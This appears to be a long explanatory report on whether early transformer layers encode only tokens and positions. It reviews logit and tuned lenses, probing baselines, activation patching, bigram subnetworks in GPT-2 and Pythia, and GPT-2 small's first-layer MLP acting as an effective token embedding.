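# Do early transformer layers only encode tokens and positions?

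## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. It processes the text through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. According to a common account, the first few layers only encode the words and their order as vectors, and all substantive processing happens in later layers.

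The claim that early layers "only encode tokens and positions" is ambiguous. It could mean that the early vectors contain only this information, or that only certain parts of the text can influence them. The same experiment can refute the claim in one sense and support it in the other.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, mostly English words and fragments of words, so a rare word or a name often becomes several tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary item. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. The token "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, because no layer has yet added information from the surrounding tokens.

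From there on, each position in the text keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. If $h_\ell$ is the stream that enters Layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

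and $h_0$ is the input before any layer has run. At the top, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last stream into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The plus sign matters here. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless another layer actively deletes it. The token embedding does not vanish just because Layer 0 has run.

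Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head computes a query vector for the receiving position and a key vector for every position it may read from. The dot products of query and keys, after a softmax, give weights $A_{i,j}$, and the head adds to position $i$ a weighted mix of what it reads at the positions $j$:

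$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_V x_j$$

In GPT-style models, $j$ ranges over position $i$ and all earlier positions. In BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, $j$ ranges over the whole input. The MLP is a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It can change a vector greatly, but it cannot bring in information from other positions.

A transformer's design guarantees that, until attention in Layer 0 has run, the residual stream at a position holds nothing about any other token. After that, the stream may hold information about any token attention can reach, however far back, because the design doesn't widen that reach gradually from layer to layer. If early layers make little use of distant text, that results from training, and only experiments can establish it.

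Whether the Layer 0 MLP receives any context also depends on how the model arranges attention and the MLP. GPT-2 applies the MLP after attention, so even its Layer 0 MLP may work on vectors with some context mixed in. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, feeds both parts the same input, so the output of its Layer 0 MLP depends only on the current token. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a course page on interpretability, also gives both parts the same input in its layer equations.

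### Where position comes in, and how to count layers

An attention score compares the contents of two vectors without reference to their order. A survey, *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), distinguishes two ways to add position information: absolute position codes, and relative codes inside attention. GPT-2 and BERT use learned absolute codes. A second table holds a vector for each position in the text, and the model adds that vector to the token embedding before Layer 0. In these models, $h_0$ therefore holds both token and position before any layer runs, so the common account, if anything, overstates the first layers' role in encoding them.

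Pythia and Llama 2, like many later models, use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. As the equations in *Translution* (2025) make plain, such a model adds no position vector at the input. It rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with their place in the text. Kim, Min and Cho (2022), in *TransforMatcher*, state the requirement that RoPE satisfies: the match between a query at place $m$ and a key at place $n$ may depend on position only through the distance,

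$$\langle f_q(x_m, m),\, f_k(x_n, n)\rangle = g(x_m, x_n, m-n)$$

If a pair of coordinates is treated as one complex number, rotation multiplies the query at position $m$ by $e^{im\theta}$ and the key at position $n$ by $e^{in\theta}$. The inner product takes the complex conjugate of one of them, so the angles subtract and leave $e^{i(m-n)\theta}$, which depends only on the tokens' relative position. The value vectors, which carry the content that attention moves, are not rotated, so no position code enters the residual stream directly. If the residual stream at a token in Llama 2 does encode that token's position, the layers had to build that information.

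In this report, Layer 0 is the first transformer block and Layer 1 is the second. The token embedding comes before both and has no number. Papers number layers differently, and an off-by-one error is serious when the dispute is about the first two or three layers. For example, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) numbers GPT-2's 48 blocks from 0 to 47, but *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) numbers the embedding 0, so its layer 1 is this report's Layer 0.

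### Three versions of the claim, and a rival

In the strict version of the claim, early layers encode only which token is at each position and where that position is. In the token-only version, an early layer's output still depends only on the current token and its position, but it may encode anything about that token, such as its usual word class or the words that tend to follow it. In the local version, the output can also depend on a few neighbouring tokens, mainly so that the model can rebuild words and names that are split across tokens.

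The three versions are nested if they are read as limits on where a state's information comes from. A state that records only its token and position cannot vary with anything else, and a state that ignores all other tokens also ignores distant ones. Proof that Layer 1 uses a word forty tokens back would therefore refute all three versions, while proof that it uses the previous token would refute only the strict and token-only versions.

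The rival view holds that early layers already do linguistic or predictive work. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early layers do predictive work. They decoded the intermediate states of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B into next-token rankings. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia ranked first after the first layer in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early top-ranked tokens. The researchers argue that early layers favour frequent tokens because a layer with little context predicts best by relying on corpus statistics.

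That is an argument against only the strict version. A layer can predict "the" without using any context, and in the extreme case without using even the current token. The same layer can therefore make early predictions and depend only on the current token. Much of the disagreement between the common account and its rival comes from treating these as opposites.

### What a state depends on, and what it encodes

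The confusion is between what a state depends on and what it encodes. We can test what a state depends on by changing one part of the input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the state vector changes. A state encodes the information that a reader or a later layer can extract from it.

The bigram guess, a prediction of the next token from the current one alone, separates them neatly. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers at all, which multiplies the embedding matrix $W_E$ straight into the unembedding:

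$$T = W_U W_E$$

A transformer with no layers only multiplies its embedding and unembedding matrices. It cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token. In larger models the same product remains as a direct path from input to output. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that this path helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Predicting "Obama" this way depends on only one token, but it uses a fact about English usage that a vector merely labelling the token as "Barack" would not contain.

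A next-token guess computed from the current token alone carries no more information, in Shannon's sense, than the token itself. But a layer can make that information easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted document. The ciphertext and the plain text carry the same mutual information with the document's topic, yet a reader without the key can use only the plain text. "Encodes" therefore has to mean that a simple function of a stated kind, usually a linear map, can recover the content from the layer's output. Under that definition, encoding the next-token guess is different from encoding the token's identity.

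The bigram guess can also be found inside trained models. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for it in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They froze the weights and learned a mask that set some of them to zero, so that the remaining weights would reproduce bigram probabilities. The mask did not cover the embedding and normalisation weights. In every model, up to about a billion parameters, they found a subset of weights whose token-by-token losses had a correlation above 0.95 with those of true bigram predictions. About ten million weights were enough regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights reached a correlation of 0.959, and the largest share of those weights was in the Layer 0 MLP.

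When Chang and Bergen removed the subset from the full model, it produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token, while removing a random subset of the same size and layout had almost no effect. One reason for caution about the subset's location is that their search found the same concentration in the Layer 0 MLP of a randomly initialised model, though the match with bigram predictions was worse there. Weights that suffice for a token-only prediction may well serve other purposes too, so the result contradicts the strict version of the claim without establishing the token-only version.

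Some properties of a word depend on more than the token. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which can be a noun or a verb, and can be the subject ("love is blind") or the direct object ("greed can blind love"). A state that depends only on the token and its position cannot track these differences, except where position happens to correlate with them. For most words, though, the token alone determines the word class, so decoding "noun" from an early layer does not show whether the layer contains information from context.

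### Lenses

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a state. nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give it this form:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding. The model computes its true output from $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, so using the lens is equivalent to setting those additions to zero. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labels or training.

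If the lens decodes a plausible next token at an early layer, the state encodes something beyond the identity of the current token, which counts against the strict version of the claim. This isn't evidence that the state encodes context, because a bigram guess, which uses only the current token, would look the same. To test for context, the experimenter has to show that the reading changes when earlier tokens change. The reading also doesn't show that later layers use what the lens displays. Northeastern teaches its students this point with a well-known case in which multilingual models seem to pass through English when translating French to Chinese, though the unembedding matrix might simply be biased towards English tokens.

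Nonsense output from the lens is only weak evidence about what a layer encodes. nostalgebraist observes that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily from layer to layer and still compute exactly the same output, yet the lens would fail completely. Something like this may happen in practice. Belrose and colleagues found that for two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often ranks the input token first in more than half the layers. Taken at face value, this result would extend the strict version of the claim deep into the network, which is hard to believe of models that predict text competently.

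Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns for each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that translate the state into the format of the last layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This removes most of the trouble with formats, so its failure is better evidence that an early state lacks a prediction, at least in a form that a linear map can extract. Its success needs more careful interpretation than the plain lens's, because a translator that receives a state with no useful content can still lower its loss by learning an offset that favours common tokens. A run of "the" and "of" at the first layer, as in the experiment of Gupta and colleagues, may therefore come partly from the lens, though they report checks on the tuned lens meant to exclude this kind of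 artefact. A linear map from the raw token embedding can also produce a rough bigram guess, as in the zero-layer model, so the fair comparison for a tuned-lens reading after Layer 0 is the same kind of lens trained on $h_0$.

### Probes and the embedding baseline

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a labelled property, for instance part of speech, from the state. The obvious worry is that the probe learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Such a task has no linguistic content, and a probe can master it only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

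$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model made of recurrent layers rather than transformer blocks. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two look equally good until the control task reveals how much the bigger one can memorise. The check remains current, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it with the same formula.

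Selectivity has a weakness as a measure that especially affects early layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot itself help a probe predict random labels. It can help when it makes word identity easy to read, because the labels depend on word identity. One expects word identity to be easy to read in early layers, so low selectivity there may reflect the representation as much as the probe.

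To judge what early layers add, it matters more to compare a probe's accuracy after those layers with its accuracy on the raw token embedding. Suppose a linear probe names the part of speech correctly for 95% of words after Layer 2. The residual stream at that point is the token embedding plus the outputs of three layers, and most words have one usual part of speech, so much of that accuracy may come straight from the embedding. If the same kind of probe gets 94% from the raw embedding, the three layers have added only one point, whereas if it gets 70%, they have added 25. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, less than a point below its accuracy on ELMo's first trained layer.

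Subtracting the baseline, $\text{Perf}(\phi) - \text{Perf}(B)$ for a state $\phi$ and an embedding $B$, can mislead in its turn. A state that held only the word classes the token does not settle would score below the embedding and look worthless. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both vectors at once and measure

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

so that the state gets credit for whatever it adds to the embedding and no penalty for what it lacks. In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. The conditional measure showed that only the portion already present in the embedding fades, and that the rest persists into deeper layers.

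A linear probe may do clearly better on a layer's state than on the embedding even if the state contains no context. The MLP may have rearranged information from the token alone so that the probe can now read it, which would contradict the strict version of the claim but not the token-only version. Words like "love" can test for context because the token stays the same while the label varies. If a probe labels these words more accurately than it would by always choosing each word's most common class, the state depends on other tokens. If it fails, the context may be missing or may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

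### Patching and ablation

Activation patching changes a model's activations during a run, whereas lenses and probes only read them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations in one run with stored ones from a run on a different input, and list causal tracing and interchange intervention among its other names. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel run. A shift towards "Paris" means this activation was enough to produce the answer in that setting.

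At early layers, the choice of position determines whether the result is informative. Copying the states of the monument's name just after Layer 0 is nearly the same as swapping the names in the prompt, so the answer could change under any version of the claim. A more informative test is to copy the state of the final "in", a token that both prompts share. If the answer changes after a patch there at Layer 1, information about the monument has already reached that position, and the token-only version of the claim is false.

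If a patch doesn't change the output, the overwritten state may not have held the information yet, or later layers may be able to retrieve it again. Gupta and colleagues showed how later layers can do this in Pythia-6.9B. They took the state at the answer position from a question about sentiment and patched it into a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they patched a layer above a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative". The early patch had little lasting effect because later layers could still collect the options from the rest of the prompt, and they could have done so whether or not the overwritten state held any information.

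Ablation removes a component's output instead of importing another. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the usual substitutes: zero, which is the crudest, an average, random values, or the output on another input. Belrose and colleagues note that a network may rely on the average output of its layers as a constant, in which case zeroing a layer disturbs the model for reasons unrelated to what that layer computes about the text.

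A collapse after Layer 0 is removed is weak evidence about what the layer does. Every later layer reads a stream that Layer 0 helped write, so the model would break even if Layer 0 only put tokens into the expected format. If the model doesn't collapse, it can do without the layer, perhaps because another component duplicates it. Chang and Bergen would call such a redundant component sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. A more informative test of the token-only version leaves the MLP in place and blocks only early attention to other positions. If a behaviour survives, it did not need those layers to mix in context. If it fails, a second run that blocks only distant positions can test the local version.

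## The logit lens on GPT-2: how quickly the input disappears from view

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as the text, and found that the input was no longer visible after a single layer. If the first layers only encoded tokens and positions, the lens ought to recover the input tokens from them. The plots in *interpreting GPT* show the lens's top-ranked vocabulary item at every second layer for twenty consecutive tokens, and it is almost never the input token at that position.

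At intermediate layers, the logit lens often gives a plausible guess at the next token. After "GPT-3, an", it gives "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", it gives "oreceptor" some layers before the model arrives at the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gives "million", though the model's final prediction is a comma and the true continuation is "billion". With depth, the lens's output usually goes from nonsense to words of about the right class or register, and then to better guesses, though some positions skip one of these stages.

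nostalgebraist had expected early layers to resemble the input and late ones the output, with a gradual change in between. To compare each layer with the model's final answer, the post uses the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the final distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the one that the lens decodes from a given layer. The divergence is huge for the raw token embedding, drops abruptly after Layer 0, and then shrinks smoothly over the remaining 47 layers. nostalgebraist took this to mean that one layer had turned the input into something closer to the final output than to the input.

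The lens returns the input token at $h_0$ because GPT-2 uses one matrix $W$ to look up token vectors and the same matrix, transposed, to score them, so the lens compares each token's vector with itself. Sharing the matrix is also a reason for the vector to change early. Apart from normalisation, the scores $WW^\top$ are symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". English word order isn't symmetric, so some layer has to break the symmetry before GPT-2 can predict even bigrams reasonably well.

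### How much of the jump comes from the measure

Readers of the post soon objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It is asymmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so one can't picture the state as jumping from the input to somewhere near the output. In an addendum, nostalgebraist agreed that the original picture was misleading.

The sensible guesses are evidence that the states contain predictions, but the size of the drop in divergence at Layer 0 is not. The raw embedding decodes to a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token, and the divergence is very large when a distribution gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. A uniform distribution over all 50,257 tokens, which contains no information, can diverge from the final output by at most $\log 50{,}257$, which is 10.8 in natural units or 15.6 in bits. nostalgebraist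 had capped the colour scale at 30, and the values for the input were far above that. Layer 0 would therefore have produced most of the drop even if it had erased the input token and put nothing in its place.

The addendum also measures the divergence in the other direction, with the input as $p$. Because the input distribution is nearly all on one token, this effectively measures how probable that token still is at each layer. That probability also falls fast after Layer 0, but the divergence changes far less than in the first direction. In many cases the input token still ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, and rank 1,000 is within the top 2% of the vocabulary.

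How far the input token falls in rank varies even between occurrences of the same token. The first, second and third commas in the passage had very different rank trajectories, which nostalgebraist attributed to context. Context may be the cause, but the commas were also at different positions, and GPT-2 adds a different position vector at each one. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, so it isn't evidence against the token-only version.

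### The case of "plasma"

Copying is a good test of whether a model has kept a token, because it can't copy a token it has lost. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that opens with "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then begins a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but in the lens the word ranks high only in the very last layers. When a text repeated itself word for word, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

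The model must have kept the word available throughout its layers. The last layers can attend to the earlier occurrence only through the residual stream at its position or at positions that have read from it, so some of those streams still identified "plasma" near the top of the network. The lens reading at the final "say" only shows when the word became the model's answer at that position. When nostalgebraist looked at the first occurrence of "plasma", the token's rank held up remarkably well through the layers.

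nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later ones can copy them, but immediately noted that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at the first mention of "GPT" in the other passage. However, a token can rank poorly and still be perfectly preserved. Layer 0 can add a large enough vector to push the input token down the list while leaving every token with its own distinct vector. A later layer can then learn to recognise "plasma" by its new vector.

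The post considers a version of this in which the state keeps "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma". nostalgebraist wasn't convinced, because layers don't share weights and each would have to learn the correspondence separately. Under this version, the very early states should also look like guesses from the current word alone. They often do, but just as often the lens gives something like "Garland" instead.

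### Models on which the lens shows noise, or only the input

"Garland" might mean that the state is empty or that the lens is misreading it, and GPT-2 alone can't settle which. Other models help. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and it extracted little of use. A modified lens that keeps the model's last layer $F_L$,

$$\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)]\,W_U$$

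helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues ran the lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 out of 32. It is hard to believe that a fluent language model does nothing for two thirds of its depth and then everything in the last third.

On BLOOM, the lens fails in the opposite way and keeps returning the input token. The three models do the same job, but through the lens their early layers appear to make predictions in GPT-2, contain noise in GPT-Neo and retain the input in BLOOM. These differences are more likely to come from the format of the vectors than from what the layers compute. Newer models look more like GPT-Neo than like GPT-2. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with one to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter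 models, the plain lens recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the network.

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to bias and drift. The lens is biased in that, averaged over many texts, it gives some vocabulary items more probability than the model's output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this mismatch was 4 or 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability, differ by 0.0068 bits. The other fault is drift. A few dimensions of the residual stream have enormous variance and appear only at certain depths, and even without them the statistics of the states move steadily away from those of the final layer.

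The tuned lens corrects for both with its learned offset and matrix. Belrose and colleagues start each translator as the identity, which gives the plain logit lens, and train it for 250 steps to match the model's own final distribution. Training on the true next tokens instead could have taught the translator patterns in English that the model hadn't learned. The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the plain lens on all the model families they tried, and it makes GPT-Neo's earlier layers readable. The directions in the states that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have an outsized effect on the model's output when removed, so the lens does pick up information that the network uses.

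GPT-Neo's first twenty layers were unreadable with the logit lens, but they contained predictive information in another format. In the very first layers, though, the translator may compute the prediction itself rather than extract it from the layer.

### Bigram subnetworks and the turn in Layer 0

Chang and Bergen went at the question through the weights. The mask $M$ that picks out their bigram subnetworks minimises

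$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x), \text{Model}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\|M\|_1}{|M|}$$

Here $P$ is the true bigram distribution and $\lambda$ sets how strongly keeping weights is penalized. Each weight starts out half kept, and a curve that steepens as the mask is trained pushes it towards being fully kept or fully removed. The full models' token losses correlate with those of bigrams at only 0.58 to 0.74, so the mask isolates a behaviour that the full model moved away from much earlier in training. In Pythia 1B, the search worked best about 4,000 steps into training, when half a million weights gave a correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.919 at the end of training. The full model's own outputs had been most bigram-like more than 2,000 steps earlier. Chang and Bergen suspect that later training gives some of the same weights subtler functions.

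They also made a more relevant measurement on the complete models. For each layer, they used 128,000 tokens in context to fit one linear map from its states back to the raw token embeddings and another forward to the states of the last layer. Such a map has complex eigenvalues $a \pm bi$, whose angles measure how far it rotates the vectors, and they took the median angle. In GPT-2 large, Layer 0 increased the median angle to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the median angle to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

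That supports the jump nostalgebraist saw, using a measure that doesn't have KL's quirk and allows for changes of format. It also makes the jump look more modest, because after Layer 0 the state is only ten degrees closer to the output than to the input. The angle measures how much rotation it takes to get back to the token embedding. It doesn't measure how accurately the embedding can be recovered, because rotating a vector destroys no information.

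The bigram subnetworks alone make much the same turn. In Pythia 160M, the subnetwork's Layer 0 turns the state 47.0 degrees away from the input and reduces its angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. A random set of weights of the same size and layout has a much weaker effect. Since bigram prediction uses only the current token, most of the turn needs no context. This fits well with both the token-only version and the idea that GPT-2's Layer 0 MLP supplies an effective embedding, a second vector for the current token alone.

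However, the search also settles on the Layer 0 MLP in untrained models. Chang and Bergen suggest that early layers may receive larger gradients, in which case the search would favour Layer 0 whatever the network has learned. Controls using masks with no penalty for keeping weights show how much such a search can achieve, as measured by correlation with bigram losses.

| Set-up | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
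|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a fully random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of random layers with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

Random layers do as well as trained ones when they are combined with the trained embedding and unembedding. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore weak evidence of what Layer 0 learned in training. The rotation in the complete models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a mask search.

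Chang and Bergen also trained a subnetwork to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. Removing the bigram subnetwork damages a model about as much as removing this one, which is slightly larger. In Pythia 1B the two overlap 15.3 times more than chance would predict. The model clearly needs the bigram subnetwork's weights, but it is less clear that it needs them for the bigram guess, since removing them may also disrupt the format that later layers expect.

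The last row of the table shows that a linear map on the raw embeddings of Pythia 1B gets very close to bigram predictions before any layer has run. The map has about four million parameters, far too few to memorise separate predictions for some 50,000 tokens, so the embeddings themselves must contain the bigram regularities. This bears on the strict version of the claim, because the input vector in this model already encodes more than the token's identity. The input vector encodes much less of this extra information in Pythia 160M, where the figure is 0.615.

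Chang and Bergen stop short of claiming that language models make bigram predictions in their early layers. They consider the logit lens too weak to find such predictions, and they don't trust the tuned lens when it finds them because it is too strong.

### Predictions or a default?

That warning applies to the early guesses that Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. Most of those guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens. With the plain logit lens, the early layers instead give mostly rare tokens from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the plain lens itself, which is reasonable, because a lens that picked tokens more or less at random would mostly pick from the tens of thousands of rare ones. Still, the frequent guesses appear only after the tuned lens's translation, which no part of the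 model performs.

They checked whether the lens was to blame. First, they found that the average probability the tuned lens gives each token at early layers matched the average in the model's final output. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training pushes any lens with an offset towards that match whatever the state contains, much as a regression with an intercept gets the average right. In a better check, they retrained the lens with the influence of the token "the" on the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. But a translator can't set each token's score separately, so an offset that raises "of" and "and" may well raise "the" too.

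Token frequency can also make the plain lens on GPT-2 look more predictive than it is. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an informal 2026 test by a self-described beginner, recorded how highly the lens ranks the model's eventual top token at each layer of GPT-2 small. After Layer 0, the median rank over 60 prompts was 43. But the readout adds a constant to each token's score regardless of the state, and this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without it, the median rank worsened to 910. That is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so some signal remained, but most of the apparent predictive ability came from a preference for common words.

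A lens that gave the same answer everywhere would match the model's final choice only as often as the model chose that token. "The" makes up 4 to 5% of the Wikipedia tokens that Gupta and colleagues counted, and model outputs favor common words somewhat more than the corpus does. Using a type of tuned lens, Lombardo and colleagues found that the model's eventual choice already ranked first after Layer 0 at about 20% of positions. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but a constant answer is unlikely to do that well, so at least some of these early guesses probably use the state.

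The extra accuracy needn't come from context, or even from Layer 0. A bigram guess would produce it, and a linear map can recover most of that guess from the raw embeddings. The simplest explanation of the early readings is that they default to frequent tokens, with some adjustment for the current token. This would also explain why, in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while content words do so only around layer 20. A lens that favours "the" will be right early whenever the answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues are probably correct that early layers contain little contextual information, but the readings are not enough to show that "the model guesses".

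### A new lens on Claude

All the models in these experiments are open ones, and most are old. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's own models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ affects the final state at the same position and all later ones, on average over a thousand prompts:

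$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Unlike the tuned lens, this method uses the effects of states on outputs and isn't trained to match the answer.

The readings are noise through roughly the first third of the network. They hardly ever match the model's next token, and the top word at one position doesn't help predict the top word at the next. Coherent content starts at about 38% of the depth. *An exploration of the J-lens*, by an outside researcher, also found a distinct early block, followed by a long middle one and a very short one at the end. Gurnee and colleagues call the early block "sensory" and write that the first layer encodes little more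 than the identity of the current token, but they state this as background and don't test it.

They caution that the noise could mean either that the early states have no content of the kind the lens detects or that the lens breaks down at that depth. One of their own results suggests that the lens misses a good deal. They think the state in the very early layers contains little besides the current token, yet at the position of a country's name, the J-lens doesn't rank that country highly until a few layers later. So a state may identify a particular word even when the lens doesn't show it. Even in the middle layers, the content that the lens can express accounts for at most a tenth of the states' variance, and much of the rest concerns syntax and bookkeeping.

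One also can't apply the J-lens to GPT-2 with confidence. In the beginner's test, it did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. However, the test fitted the lens on at most 150 text sequences, compared with a thousand prompts in the original work, and scored it largely on next-token prediction, which isn't what the J-lens is for.

To check that the boundary at 38% was real, Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment whose main measurement needs no lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

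$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, for sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer they recorded where the state lay on the line between the pure-B state and the pure-A state. In the early layers it moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth it stayed near one end and then switched abruptly to the other.

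For a third of Claude's depth, the part of the state that distinguishes two countries roughly follows the input embedding, and the network hasn't yet settled on one of them. This is the paper's best support for the common account of early layers, and the model was released in 2025. But it bears only on how the state represents the current token. Both ends of the line come from the same sentence, so whatever the state holds about the surrounding words is largely the same at each end, and the measurement doesn't capture it.

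## The first MLP of GPT-2 small as a second token embedding

GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, provides the best evidence for the token-only version of the claim. Its later layers seem to identify a token mainly from a vector that the Layer 0 MLP computes, and they no longer need the token embedding once they have that vector. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues call this vector the effective embedding in *Copy Suppression* (2023).

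The researchers needed a second token embedding to study a single attention head, head 7 in Layer 10. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. To work out from the weights how the head treats every token in the vocabulary, the researchers needed one vector per token that resembles the head's input at that token's position. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small had found that where a computation depends on the input token, the output of the Layer 0 MLP often matters more than the token embedding, which was the obvious candidate.

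To compute the effective embedding of a token $t$, one looks up its token embedding $e_t$, switches off attention in Layer 0 so that nothing arrives from other positions, and runs the MLP on the result:

$$\text{EE}(t) = \text{MLP}_0(e_t)$$

(The formula leaves out normalisation.) In an ordinary run, the MLP at position $i$ receives more than this,

$$m_i = \text{MLP}_0(e_t + p_i + a_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the position vector and $a_i$ is what attention in Layer 0 has added. $\text{EE}(t)$ depends only on the token because its definition removes everything else. One can compute it once for each vocabulary item and get a second table in the shape of the first. How close $m_i$ stays to $\text{EE}(t)$ in real text is a separate question, which the definition can't answer.

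The second table works well for the head in Layer 10. McDougall and colleagues multiplied it by the head's weights and the unembedding to see how the head would change the output scores if it attended to each token in turn. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They also calculated which effective embedding the head would attend to most when the model is predicting a given word, and in 95.72% of cases it was that word's own. The match became much worse when they used effective embeddings on both sides of the comparison, so the head pairs a word's output vector with the same word's effective embedding rather than simply matching similar vectors.

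### Why shared matrices may create the need

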